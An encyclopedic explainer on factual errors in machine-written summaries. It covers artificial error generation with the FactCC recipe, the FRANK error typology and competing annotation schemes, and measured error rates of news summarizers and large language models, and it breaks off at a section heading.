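# Artificial and real factual errors in machine-written summaries

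## What are artificial summary errors, and why are models trained on them?

In automatic summarization, a computer program writes a shorter version of a text that keeps its main content. Extractive summarizers copy sentences from the document, while abstractive summarizers write new sentences, which can be wrong. For example, a CNN article said the video game Space Invaders was developed in the late 1970s, but a summarizer wrote that it was developed in 1970. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2020) includes this example and cites estimates from 2018 and 2019 that up to 30% of abstractive summaries had such inconsistencies with their source.

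One way to catch factual errors in machine-written summaries is to have a second program check them. The checker has to learn from examples of good and bad summaries, and bad ones are hard to find. Researchers therefore create artificial errors by taking a correct sentence and swapping a name, changing a number or inserting a "not". They can easily produce millions of these, but a checker trained on them may not recognise the errors that summarizers actually make.

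### Support and truth

Here, a factual error is a statement in a summary that the source document contradicts or does not support, even if the statement is true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a BBC article on Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. A summary that dates the election to 2016 gives the correct year but still contains a factual error, because readers can't get the year from the article. A summary that faithfully repeats a newspaper's mistake, however, has no factual error.

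The added year is an extrinsic error because it isn't in the source, whereas an intrinsic error misuses information that is. For example, another summarizer given the same article called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", although the article mentions Khan only as Goldsmith's likely Labour rival and names Boris Johnson as the mayor at the time.

This definition is disputed. Maynez and colleagues themselves argued that a summary may add background knowledge if the addition is true and improves the summary. The dispute made little difference in their data, where over 90% of the extrinsic additions were false. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) relied on that finding in *SummaC* when they gave both kinds of addition the same label. The finding may hold less well for later models, because Maynez and colleagues also found that pretrained summarizers, the strongest they tested, got the highest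 share of their additions right. It can also be unclear whether an inference from the document counts as supported. Goyal and Durrett (2021) note in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* that no standard settles this, so the answer depends on each dataset's annotators.

### Detectors and reward models

A factuality detector takes a document and a summary and predicts whether the document supports the summary. Developers can use one to compare summarizers or to hold back bad summaries. It can also help human checkers. Kryściński and colleagues built a version that highlights the suspicious words and the relevant passage of the article, and annotators who saw the highlights worked 21% faster. Goyal and Durrett ran a detector on the summaries used to train a summarizer, and had the training skip the words the detector marked as unsupported.

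A factuality reward model scores summaries as a detector does, but its score is used to choose among candidate summaries or to train the summarizer. During training, the summarizer writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring output more likely. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) describes a summarizer trained with factuality rewards. According to Laban and colleagues, such methods often use off-the-shelf detectors.

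Speed matters for this use because training calls the scorer repeatedly. Laban and colleagues found that a classifier trained on artificial errors processed 13,900 documents a minute on one graphics card. QuestEval, a checker that generates questions and compares the answers found in the document and in the summary, processed about 23 a minute.

### Why bad examples are scarce

A negative is a summary labelled as containing a factual error and used as a bad example in training. The natural source of negatives is the output of real summarizers. A sampled error is one that a summarizer made when it was meant to summarize correctly, and that someone later found and labelled.

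Finding a factual error in a summary requires reading the document it summarizes. The articles behind the test set of Kryściński and colleagues average 33 sentences, and checking a single summary sentence can require several of them. When the team had crowd workers check 100 summary sentences without highlights, the workers averaged 225 seconds per sentence and agreed only slightly (Fleiss' kappa was 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The team tried to crowdsource a larger set, but the labels were too unreliable to use, so they labelled all 1,434 validation and test examples themselves. Maynez and colleagues limited their labelling to 500 articles because of the cost.

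Careful annotation procedures help. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) divided the judgement into named error categories, trained and tested their crowd workers, and had three workers label each sentence. The majority label agreed almost perfectly with an expert's (a kappa of 0.86, on 201 items). But this produced 2,250 labelled summaries, which make a good test set but are few for training a model.

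The other difficulty is that good summarizers rarely make errors. In *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summaries Using Entity Retrieval*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) count 62 unsupported items among the 503 in the test set of Kryściński and colleagues, or about 12%. At that rate, annotators would have to check about four million summary sentences against their articles to find half a million negatives. But the error rate depends on the summarizer. Across the six labelled datasets that Laban and colleagues assembled, the share of supported summaries ranges from under 7% to over 90%. Where nearly all summaries are unsupported, negatives are plentiful and the only difficulty is the reading needed to label them.

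### The FactCC recipe

Kryściński and colleagues avoided both costs with a procedure that has become the standard example of its kind. It goes by the name of FactCC, after the detector they trained with it. It needs nothing but a pile of unlabelled articles. Suppose that one of them is this invented one:

> Harwick council will close the Mill Lane bridge on 20 June. Engineer Ruth Adler said on 3 May that her team had found 14 cracks in the bridge. Tom Osei, the deputy mayor, said that repairs would take 6 weeks.

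The program picks a sentence at random, here the second, and adds it to the dataset as supported because it comes from the document word for word. It also makes paraphrases by back-translation, which means automatically translating the sentence into another language (French, German, Chinese, Spanish or Russian) and then back into English. This changes some of the wording but should preserve the meaning, so the program labels the paraphrases as supported too.

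Each original sentence and paraphrase is then edited in several ways that change its meaning, and each edited version enters the dataset labeled as unsupported. For the entity and number swaps, a tagging program marks the names, dates and quantities in the article, and the replacement is chosen from these. The pronoun swap replaces a gendered pronoun with another of the same grammatical type. The negation edit finds an auxiliary verb and adds or removes "not".

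| Edit | Sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | Engineer Ruth Adler said on 3 May that her team had found 14 cracks in the bridge. | Supported |
| Back-translation | On 3 May, engineer Ruth Adler reported that her team had discovered 14 cracks in the bridge. | Supported |
| Entity swap | Engineer **Tom Osei** said on 3 May that her team had found 14 cracks in the bridge. | Unsupported |
| Number swap | Engineer Ruth Adler said on 3 May that her team had found **6** cracks in the bridge. | Unsupported |
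| Date swap | Engineer Ruth Adler said on **20 June** that her team had found 14 cracks in the bridge. | Unsupported |
| Pronoun swap | Engineer Ruth Adler said on 3 May that **his** team had found 14 cracks in the bridge. | Unsupported |
| Negation | Engineer Ruth Adler said on 3 May that her team **hadn't** found 14 cracks in the bridge. | Unsupported |
| Noise | Engineer Ruth Adler said **said** on 3 May that her team had found 14 cracks in the bridge. | Unchanged |

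The program adds noise (the last row) by randomly duplicating or dropping words, with a preset probability at each word. This doesn't change the label. Neural summarizers of the time produced similar noise, and the detector was meant to tolerate it.

A rule-based corruption is a negative made by a fixed edit of this sort. Some rules allow swaps between different types of item. FactCC groups dates with other numbers, so a random draw could also have made Adler's team find "20 June cracks". (*Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (2022), which reports results on FactCC-style edits by type, lists date swaps separately.) FactCC also groups the names of people, places and institutions together, and an example in its paper turns "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux". Other versions are stricter. *CLIFF* (2021), a method that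 trains summarizers partly on bad examples, replaces a name only with another of the same type, so an owl found starving in Flintshire becomes one found in Bettisfield.

The label is assigned based on the edit, without anyone reading the output. The program can also record the position of the words it changed, and the highlighting detector learned to highlight from these records. The label will usually be right, but an edit can produce a sentence that the article still supports. If the invented article had also said that Adler repeated her finding on 20 June, the date swap would have produced a supported sentence labelled as an error.

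Some researchers edit the human-written reference summary of an article instead of a sentence from the article. Lee and colleagues swapped an entity in half of their reference summaries to train a program that corrects errors. In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) inserted up to three errors per reference summary to test whether various automatic metrics would detect them. Negatives made this way read more like summaries, but the unedited text is not guaranteed to be supported by the article, since its human author may have included something the article lacks.

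Kryściński and colleagues used the original recipe to generate 1,003,355 examples, 50.2% of them negative. They then trained BERT, a language model of 110 million parameters and small by later standards, on these examples in about 23 hours on eight graphics cards. Laban and colleagues later used 10,000 of the examples to tune their own detector, and *Benchmarking Llama2, Mistral, Gemma and GPT for Factuality, Toxicity, Bias and Propensity* (2024) reuses FactCC's edited sentences to test large language models.

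### Two news datasets and one measure

Most experiments on artificial errors use summarizers trained on one of two news collections, and the difference between the two matters a good deal.

CNN/DailyMail pairs articles from the two outlets with summaries. *Get To The Point* (2017) reports 287,226 training pairs, with articles averaging 781 tokens (words or punctuation marks) and summaries averaging 56 tokens, or 3.75 sentences. The summaries stay close to the source, and about 17% of their words do not occur in the article.

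Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) introduced XSum in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* They collected 226,711 BBC articles from 2010 to 2017, each of which opens with a professionally written introductory sentence. They removed that sentence and used it as the summary of the remaining text. The summaries average 23 words. In them, 36% of the words and 83% of the two-word sequences do not appear in the article, compared with about 54% of two-word sequences in CNN/DailyMail. A summarizer therefore has to combine and rephrase information rather than copy it. Because journalists have no reason to repeat everything in the opening sentence later on, the reference summary often contains true facts that the rest of the article lacks. A summarizer trained on such pairs learns to add facts that are not in the text it is given.

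The two collections also differ in how often summarizers go wrong on them, and that makes plain accuracy a poor measure of a detector. Take the 503 items of the FactCC test set, of which 441 are supported. A detector that approves everything is right 87.7% of the time and has caught nothing. On a set of XSum summaries where only one in ten is supported, a detector that rejects everything does equally well. Researchers therefore mostly report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported and on unsupported summaries:

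balanced accuracy = ½ × [ TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP) ]

TP is the number of supported summaries the detector approves, and FN is the number it wrongly rejects. TN is the number of unsupported summaries it rejects, and FP is the number it wrongly approves. A detector that approves everything now scores 50%, as does one that guesses. A detector that approves 397 of the 441 supported summaries (90%) and rejects 31 of the 62 unsupported ones (50%) scores 70%. Its plain accuracy would be 85.1%, lower than that of the detector that approves everything.

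Many detectors output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold below which a summary counts as unsupported. The figure doesn't show this choice. Laban and colleagues choose a separate threshold for each dataset using labelled validation examples, which a user with a new kind of document may not have.

### The transfer assumption

Training on FactCC data teaches a model to tell edited sentences from unedited ones, but its users want it to identify which summaries written by real systems are unsupported. The method relies on the assumption that a model that can do the first task can also do the second. Goyal and Durrett point out that earlier work had made this assumption implicitly, and they set out to test it.

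The assumption was reasonable in 2019, because Kryściński and colleagues had studied the output of the leading summarizers before writing their rules. Most of the errors they saw involved wrong names, numbers or pronouns, while negations and lapses of common sense were less frequent. Most summaries did little more than paraphrase single sentences or short passages. To imitate these summaries and their errors, they sampled single sentences and edited them. But both observations describe the summarizers of that period, and neither applies well to a summarizer that combines four sentences into one.

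The assumption also requires real summarizers to make the kinds of errors that the edits cover, and those errors to be about as easy to see as the artificial ones. Correct summaries must also look enough like unedited article sentences for the detector to accept them. This last condition is hard to meet on XSum, where a good summary shares few phrases with its article. On many of the FactCC examples, a model could do well by finding the closest sentence in the article and checking whether a word has changed. How well that skill transfers to real summaries depends on what errors summarizers make.

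## How are factual errors in summaries classified?

Comparing artificial errors with those of real summarizers requires a way to classify both. The scheme that Pagnoni and colleagues designed for FRANK, their collection of labelled news summaries, is suitable because it classifies errors by which part of a statement is wrong. The editing rules that create artificial errors also change a particular part of a statement.

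### The FRANK typology

Three of the seven categories come from frame semantics, a theory of meaning in linguistics. A frame is a schematic description of an event, relation or state. It has a predicate, usually a verb, and a list of participants called frame elements. Core elements are essential to the meaning. For example, an approval needs someone who approves and something to approve. Non-core elements, such as time and place, add description. A summary can get the predicate wrong (a predicate error), a core element wrong (an entity error) or a non-core element wrong (a circumstance error).

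Summaries of several sentences can also contain errors in how statements connect. To classify these errors, Pagnoni and colleagues drew on discourse analysis, including rhetorical structure theory, which describes how one part of a text relates to another, for instance by giving its cause or background. Coreference errors involve pronouns and other words that refer to something mentioned earlier. Discourse link errors involve the order of events or the logical connection between them.

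The last two categories are for statements that a reader can't check against the article because the information isn't there (out-of-article errors) or the sentence is too garbled to have a clear meaning (grammatical errors).

Pagnoni and colleagues illustrate all seven with a short passage about vaccines. According to the passage, the US drug regulator, the FDA, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after a 2014 outbreak. Scientists had to sequence Ebola's DNA, then identify possible vaccines and finally run successful trials. Scientists think a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready this year, although trials have begun. The examples below are adapted from theirs.

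| Where the error lies | Category | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one statement | Predicate | The verb or relation | The FDA **rejected** the Ebola vaccine in 2019. |
| Within one statement | Entity | A main participant, or an attribute of one | The FDA approved the **COVID-19** vaccine in 2019. |
| Within one statement | Circumstance | Time, place, manner and the like | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in **2014**. |
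| Between statements | Coreference | A pronoun or other reference has the wrong referent or none | The first Ebola vaccine arrived in 2019. **They** say a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year. |
| Between statements | Discourse link | Order in time, or logical connection | Scientists had to run successful trials, **then** sequence the DNA. |
| No way to check | Out-of-article | The information isn't in the article | **China** has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. |
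| No way to check | Grammatical | The sentence has no clear meaning | The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started. |

Some of these categories are broader than their examples. Entity errors include swapped roles. If an article reports that Adler criticised Osei and the summary says that Osei criticised Adler, that is an entity error even though both names are in the article. Circumstance errors include wrong modality, such as "will" where the article has "may". Out-of-article errors range from an invented event to a single added detail. In the China example, the passage mentions that trials have begun, and only the country is new. Minor grammatical slips don't count as errors.

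Annotators chose "other" for only about 1% of errors, which Pagnoni and colleagues take as evidence that the typology is complete. It was at least complete enough for the errors that news summarizers made at the time.

### How well annotators agree on categories

Pagnoni and colleagues collected summaries of 250 CNN/DailyMail articles from five systems and of 250 XSum articles from four systems. The 2,250 summaries contain 4,942 sentences. The three workers assigned to each sentence read it in the context of its summary, decided whether it was factual and, if it wasn't, chose one or more error categories. Each XSum summary has only one sentence, so nearly all the evidence on errors between statements comes from CNN/DailyMail.

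To label the real errors in FRANK, workers first had to score at least 85% on a test that contained every category. Pagnoni and colleagues kept checking them during the job by adding sentences with artificial errors to the ends of some summaries. These sentences had an inserted negation, a swapped pronoun or scrambled words, or came from a different article. Workers who got fewer than half of them right lost access to the task.

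The three workers agreed on whether a sentence was factual with a kappa of 0.58, and on average 91% of them sided with the majority. They agreed less about error categories. Among sentences that all three called non-factual, kappa was only 0.39, and on average 73.9% sided with the majority, slightly more than two out of three. The majority and an expert agreed with a kappa of 0.86, but only on whether a sentence was factual, so this doesn't show that the categories are reliable.

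Small differences in a category's share of errors therefore mean little. If predicate errors make up 10% of the errors in one set of summaries and 13% in another, three different annotators might have found more in the first set. A difference between 5% and 40% is much harder to attribute to the choice of annotators.

Pagnoni and colleagues also found a pattern in the disagreements where two workers chose the same category and the third chose another. When two chose predicate error, the third often chose out-of-article error. The same happened with circumstance errors, but less often. Workers evidently differed over whether the article contradicted a claim or merely failed to mention it. In a few cases, workers also mistook discourse link errors for predicate or entity errors.

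Coreference errors were easy to miss. When two workers marked one and the third disagreed, the third saw no error in 69.7% of cases. Pagnoni and colleagues had noticed the same problem in their practice tutorials. Someone who has just read the article knows who "they" are and easily overlooks that the summary never introduced them. The instructions warned about this, but workers still missed such errors, so FRANK's count of them is probably too low.

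### Where the editing rules fall

We can apply the FactCC rules from the previous section to the Ebola passage. Pagnoni and colleagues classed negation as a predicate error and a pronoun swap as a coreference error in their checks on workers. The other placements in this table follow from Pagnoni and colleagues' definitions.

| Rule | Possible result | FRANK category |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | The FDA approved the first **COVID-19** vaccine in 2019. | Entity |
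| Entity swap, on a place | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 in the **FDA**. | Circumstance |
| Date swap | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in **2014**. | Circumstance |
| Number swap | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine **2014** years after the outbreak. | Circumstance |
| Negation | Clinical trials have **not** already started. | Predicate |
| Pronoun swap | No change, because the passage has no gendered pronoun | None |
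| Noise (a dropped verb) | The FDA the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. | Grammatical, but FactCC labels it as supported |

Most of the results are entity or circumstance errors. The rule selects words by type, but which of the two errors a swap produces depends on the word's role in the sentence. The entity swap produces an entity error when it changes the vaccine and a circumstance error when it changes the place. The same is true of number swaps. In the invented article about the Mill Lane bridge, changing "14 cracks" to "6 cracks" creates an entity error because it gives a participant a wrong attribute, while changing the number in "five years after the outbreak" creates a circumstance error. Someone therefore has to read the sentences to count the errors in each FRANK category, since a count of how often each rule was used is not enough.

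Negation is the only rule that produces predicate errors. It can turn "approved" into "did not approve", but no rule replaces "approved" with a different verb, such as "rejected", "delayed" or "recommended". No rule exchanges two participants either. The closest rule replaces one name with another but leaves the second name where it was, so the same person may end up in both roles.

FactCC produces no out-of-article errors because it takes its replacements from the article being summarized. To produce them, a program would have to bring in material from elsewhere, as Pagnoni and colleagues did when they inserted sentences from other articles.

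FactCC doesn't generate discourse link errors either. A single sentence can contain one, as in the FRANK example, where the passage gives the steps of vaccine development in one sentence and the summary puts them in the wrong order. A program could imitate this error by swapping the clauses on either side of "then", but FactCC has no such rule. It also can't create false links between separate sentences, such as a "because" that joins two unrelated events, since it edits one sentence at a time.

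### Two errors under one label

The mapping is most misleading for coreference errors. The pronoun swap nominally covers this category, but when "her team" becomes "his team" in the bridge example, the reader can find the mistake by comparing one word with the article.

FRANK's example of a coreference error is "They say a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year". The pronoun is rightly plural and would be correct if the summary had mentioned scientists. The claim agrees with the article, but the summarizer lost the pronoun's referent when it selected and shortened sentences. The natural way to imitate this error is to delete the earlier mention of the scientists, since swapping "they" for another pronoun wouldn't reproduce it.

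The FactCC recipe may even train a model to accept some coreference errors. Suppose the program picks the article sentence "She said that repairs would take six weeks." As a summary on its own, this sentence has a coreference error by FRANK's definition, because the reader can't tell who "she" is. FactCC would still label it as supported.

Pagnoni and colleagues concluded from their tests of detectors that artificial errors would have to go beyond simple pronoun swaps to teach a model about errors between statements. *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) puts both wrong and ambiguous references in a single "pronoun error" category. It also treats negation as a separate category, whereas FRANK would count it as a predicate error. Its typical negation error occurs when somebody in a chat proposes a plan, nobody confirms it, and the summary draws the wrong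 conclusion. This is rather different from the error a program creates by inserting "not" into a clear statement.

### Other ways of dividing errors

Whether an error is intrinsic or extrinsic depends only on where the wrong information came from. Pagnoni and colleagues equate their out-of-article category with extrinsic errors, but errors that fit their other categories can be extrinsic too. A summary that wrongly dates an approval to 2014, a year that appears in the passage, makes an intrinsic circumstance error. If the summary instead gives 2017, which appears nowhere in the passage, an annotator could defend labeling the error as either circumstance or out-of-article. Workers did confuse these two categories, as one would expect from cases like this.

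Goyal and Durrett avoided the overlap by recording both things at once. They sorted errors into entity-related, event-related and noun-phrase-related ones, and divided each group into intrinsic and extrinsic. A fourth group, for ungrammatical or repetitive text and the like, has no such division. Their illustration is an article about Apple's dispute with Australian customers over the new iPad, which mentions a lawyer named Paul Anastassiou and a network run by Telstra:

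- "Paul Telstra" is an intrinsic entity error, since it combines two names from the article.
- A claim that Apple's lawyer had never promised something, when the article attributes this to Apple, is an intrinsic event error.
- A press conference that the article doesn't mention is an extrinsic event error.
- A made-up description attached to a noun is an extrinsic noun-phrase error.

Goyal and Durrett define "entity error" more narrowly than FRANK does. They use it for errors in the names, quantities and dates themselves, and they class an event with the wrong participant as an event error. In FRANK, a wrong participant is the standard case of an entity error. Read literally, Goyal and Durrett's definition would also make most name swaps event errors. But they report that almost all the intrinsic event errors in their FactCC-style data came from pronoun swaps, so they must have counted name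 swaps as entity errors. A pronoun swap is therefore an event error for Goyal and Durrett but a coreference error in FRANK.

Two of the paper's authors labelled the errors. On 50 summaries that both read, they agreed 74% of the time on which words were wrong, and where both had marked the same words, they agreed on the category 84% of the time. These percentages include agreement by chance, so they can't be compared with FRANK's kappas, which correct for it, to show that the smaller scheme is more reliable. People would probably also agree more often when using a scheme they had designed.

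Papers that use FRANK don't all use it the same way. *FRSUM* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) used it to evaluate a method of training summarizers not to confuse names and numbers. It kept the predicate, entity, circumstance and out-of-article categories and put everything else under "other", so it doesn't count coreference or discourse link errors separately. It also used the circumstance category mainly for wrong numbers, so a summary that says six cracks instead of 14 would probably count as a circumstance error. Its two professional annotators reached a kappa of 0.70 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.45 on XSum.

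*DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a framework for errors in dialogue summaries, mentions a scheme that places predicate and circumstance errors under a broader category of entity errors. According to *DIAL-SUMMER*, the lack of a standard classification makes it hard to compare summarizers and datasets across papers.

### Schemes for language-model summaries

Researchers who examined summaries by large language models added categories for errors that involve no wrong name or number. In *TofuEval*, Tang, Shalyminov and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, summarize particular topics from 100 interviews and city council meetings. Professional linguistic annotators labelled the summary sentences and explained the errors they found. Tang and colleagues then sorted the errors into seven types, adding new types to an earlier scheme for short chats because long transcripts are more complex.

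Three of their types are familiar: extrinsic information, contradiction and mis-referencing (attaching a property or event to the wrong entity). The other four have no close counterpart among the editing rules:

- **Opinion stated as fact.** A summary claims that airlines have forfeited the right to regulate themselves, which was one speaker's opinion.
- **Reasoning error.** Three carmakers plan to cut 30,000, 30,000 and 40,000 jobs, and the summary gives a total of 300,000.
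- **Tense or modality error.** A ruling could allow thousands of students to graduate, and the summary has the judge already allowing it.
- **Nuanced meaning shift.** A trial that is due to resume on Monday is due to "begin" in the summary.

Some of these errors would fit into FRANK. It counts modality as a circumstance, and "begin" for "resume" could be a predicate error. But an annotator using FRANK would put the judge's ruling and a swapped date in the same category. The carmakers' total would also look like a number swap, although the correct figure of 100,000 needn't appear in the transcript. A reader has to add up the three numbers to find the error.

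Opinion stated as fact is harder to place in FRANK. If a summary of the Ebola passage drops "scientists say" but keeps the forecast about the COVID-19 vaccine, the names, the verb and the date are all still right. Tang and colleagues, however, did not ask annotators to mark errors that span more than one sentence, because the task was already complex. Their scheme therefore lacks FRANK's category for links between sentences, though it is more detailed about errors within a sentence.

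*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu et al., 2024) uses fewer, broader types. It contains nearly 18,000 texts, including news summaries, that six language models wrote from supplied sources. Annotators marked the unsupported words and labelled each error as either a conflict with the source or baseless information, and as either evident or subtle. Evident conflicts include wrong numbers and misspelled names, so most rule-based corruptions would be in this category. Subtle conflicts often replace a term with one that has different implications or severity. Subtle baseless information adds an inference or a sentiment that the source doesn't state.

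In RAGTruth, two annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but only 78.8% of the marked passages. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) counts just 339 characters of subtle conflicts in summaries, out of about 18,000 characters of marked error. RAGTruth summaries therefore provide little material for studying subtle conflicts.

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) also classifies errors by whether a reader would object to them. Annotators marked a passage as benign if it was unsupported but true or sensible enough for a reader to accept, and as questionable if people might disagree about whether it was an error. They marked all other errors as unwanted, and as either intrinsic or extrinsic. The 660 summaries came from ten language models, and the sources were chosen because automatic detectors disagreed about many of their summaries.

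Annotators agreed less when the extra labels were included. Bao and colleagues gave each summary the worst label an annotator had used in it, then measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Alpha was 0.748 for consistent against unwanted summaries. It fell to 0.679 when they added the benign summaries to the consistent ones, and to 0.58 with questionable as a third class. These figures were calculated after the annotators had met to discuss their differences. In the first round, when they worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as zero, although most of them were specialists in detecting such errors.

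The "questionable" label is useful when experts can't agree on whether a summary contains an error, because a yes-or-no label would hide their disagreement. Rule-based corruptions have little of this uncertainty, because the changed word is known. Nearly all of them would be "unwanted, intrinsic" in FaithBench.

### Why the schemes don't translate

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compared these and other schemes in a study of how researchers test detectors. They found several recurring groups of errors. For example, one group includes RAGTruth's conflicts, TofuEval's contradictions and FaithBench's unwanted intrinsic errors, and another includes baseless information, extrinsic information and FRANK's out-of-article errors. But they describe the correspondences as many-to-many, meaning that a category in one scheme can match several in another, and vice versa.

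The table below applies the published definitions to five errors. Annotators could dispute some of the entries. The election year comes from the Goldsmith example in the previous section.

| Error | Pagnoni and colleagues | Goyal and Durrett | Tang and colleagues | Niu and colleagues | Bao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 for Ebola | Entity | Entity, intrinsic | Mis-referencing | Evident conflict | Unwanted, intrinsic |
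| "His team" for "her team" | Coreference | Event, intrinsic | Mis-referencing | Evident conflict | Unwanted, intrinsic |
| "They" with no referent | Coreference | No clear place | Outside the scheme if it spans sentences | No clear place | No clear place |
| True but unsupported election year | Out-of-article | Entity, extrinsic | Extrinsic information | Evident baseless information | Benign |
| "Scientists say" left out | No clear place | No clear place | Opinion stated as fact | Perhaps subtle conflict | Perhaps questionable |

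Three of the other schemes give the name swap and the pronoun swap the same label, but FRANK separates them. FRANK instead groups the pronoun swap with the missing referent, which the others label separately. Counts from one scheme cannot be converted into counts for another because the labels don't contain the information needed for the conversion.

Belikova and Rykov attribute the differences between similar-sounding categories to the task, the evidence that counts and the rules for annotators. The election year example shows how much the evidence matters. Niu and colleagues counted true but unsupported details as errors, reasoning that language models often get such details wrong and may have outdated knowledge. They marked details that might be true separately, so that others could choose not to count them as errors. Bao and colleagues let annotators use knowledge of the world, and used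 "extrinsic" only for additions that are not factual. Their definition of an extrinsic error is therefore narrower than that of Maynez and colleagues.

However, the categories do not depend on where an error came from, so the same annotators can apply one scheme to both edited sentences and the output of real summarizers, as Goyal and Durrett did. Disagreements between annotators still affect these comparisons, but there is no need to convert labels from one scheme to another.

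## Which errors do summarizers make?

Pagnoni and colleagues found at least one factual error in 92% of the XSum summaries they collected for FRANK, and in 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries. The gap is wider per sentence, because an XSum summary has one sentence and a CNN/DailyMail summary has about three. If errors occur independently in each sentence, about 17% of the CNN/DailyMail sentences would contain one.

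The most frequent errors were out-of-article and entity errors on XSum, and entity and coreference errors on CNN/DailyMail. Part of this difference comes from the format, because FRANK also counts errors between statements, and XSum's one-sentence summaries have no room for them. The rest is consistent with the systems having learned from XSum's reference summaries to add facts that are not in the article.

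### Better summarizers made different errors

These averages combine systems with very different error rates. On CNN/DailyMail, a basic neural summarizer made errors in 74% of its summaries, and a system called Bottom-Up in 62%. BERTSum and BART, which were trained on large amounts of general text before learning to summarize, made errors in 23% and 27%.

Pagnoni and colleagues concluded that this pretraining improves factuality. But the pointer-generator network, an older system without pretraining, had an error rate of only 26%. It copies large parts of the article, often whole sentences, and a copied sentence is rarely wrong. On XSum, where a summarizer can't do well by copying, the same network made errors in more than 96% of its summaries. The best system on XSum was pretrained, and 83% of its summaries still had errors.

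On CNN/DailyMail, the pretrained systems improved by making fewer errors within a statement (wrong verbs, participants and circumstances). Coreference and discourse link errors made up a larger share of the remaining errors, but this doesn't mean the pretrained systems made more of them. Suppose one summarizer makes 40 errors within statements and 10 between them, and a better one makes 15 and 10. The share of errors between statements doubles from 20% to 40%, although their number stays the same.

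For artificial data, however, the share is what counts. The FactCC edits mostly imitate errors within statements, which better summarizers had begun to avoid.

### Real and artificial errors under one scheme

Goyal and Durrett compared real and artificial errors by labelling both by hand with their own categories. The real errors came from 100 XSum summaries by BART and 50 CNN/DailyMail summaries by ten older systems. The artificial errors came from two sets, one made with the FactCC recipe and the other with a paraphrasing model. From the paraphrasing model, they took the tenth most likely paraphrase of each reference summary, expecting that one ranked so low would probably contain mistakes, and labelled any new information in it as unsupported. These mistakes were meant to look more like a summarizer's own because a neural model had made them while generating text.

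Neither artificial set had the same mix of errors as the real summaries. Of BART's errors on XSum, 60% were extrinsic, a type FactCC doesn't produce. Goyal and Durrett attribute the other 40%, the intrinsic errors, largely to BART combining information from distant parts of an article. The FactCC edits don't imitate this either.

Only 14% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries contained errors, and most of these were intrinsic event errors that arose when a summarizer shortened a sentence or fused two. In one summary, two boys from Delaware are in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", but they were in hospital after a trip there. All the names are correct, and the place appears in the story. A program that swaps one place for another could produce the same sentence only by luck. The pronoun swaps that FactCC includes in this category do not resemble this error.

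The samples are small, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The difference between the two datasets is much more reliable. Pagnoni and colleagues also found it, using other annotators, other error categories and mostly other summarizers. Goyal and Durrett concluded that artificial errors modelled on one of these datasets are unlikely to suit the other.

Some recent artificial sets cover many more categories. *InFi-Check* (2026) has a separate procedure for nearly every category in FRANK. Besides swapping entities and circumstances, it reverses logical relationships, merges sentences so that a reference becomes incorrect, and adds outside information. It also changes predictions into facts. For example, a prediction that 2023's cinema takings "should still reach" $9 billion becomes a claim that they have already reached it. These procedures cover the categories that the FactCC recipe misses.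 But the builders of such a set still decide how many examples of each category to make. To choose realistic proportions, they need measurements of how often each kind of error occurs in the output of the summarizers they care about.

### Language models on news

The summarizers in these comparisons were trained and tested on the same dataset. Large language models can summarize from an instruction alone, and RAGTruth has the most extensive labels for their news summaries. For this dataset, Niu and colleagues gave 943 articles to six models from 2023. Their annotators found errors in 30.9% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 27.6% of the summaries of more recent news.

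These rates are close to BART's 27% in FRANK, which might suggest that little had changed. The figures for single models are very different:

| Model | Summaries with errors (of 943) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 54 | 5.7% |
| GPT-4 | 74 | 7.8% |
| Llama-2-70B | 212 | 22.5% |
| Llama-2-13B | 295 | 31.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 434 | 46.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 617 | 65.4% |

All six models summarized the same articles, and the same team annotated the summaries, so differences in their errors are good evidence of differences between the models. The two GPT models account for only 128 of the 1,686 RAGTruth summaries with errors, less than 8%. RAGTruth's error mix therefore mostly reflects Llama-2 and Mistral, and a detector trained on these summaries would be trained mostly on those models' mistakes.

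Across RAGTruth's three tasks (summarization, question answering, and writing descriptions of businesses from data), unsupported additions were much more common than conflicts with the source. The FactCC mix, by contrast, consists almost entirely of conflicts. RAGTruth's imbalance was greatest in question answering, so it may be smaller in the summaries. Evident errors made up a large part of both the additions and the conflicts.

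Annotators marked 2,072 passages in the 1,686 faulty summaries, or 1.2 per summary, so at least three quarters of these summaries had only one. In this respect they resemble rule-based corruptions, in which a single edit usually spoils an otherwise correct sentence. Longer articles led to more errors, with an average of 0.29 marked passages per summary for the shortest third of articles and 0.44 for the longest third. Niu and colleagues suggest that the models did no worse on recent news because those articles were shorter.

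### Meetings, bills and medical papers

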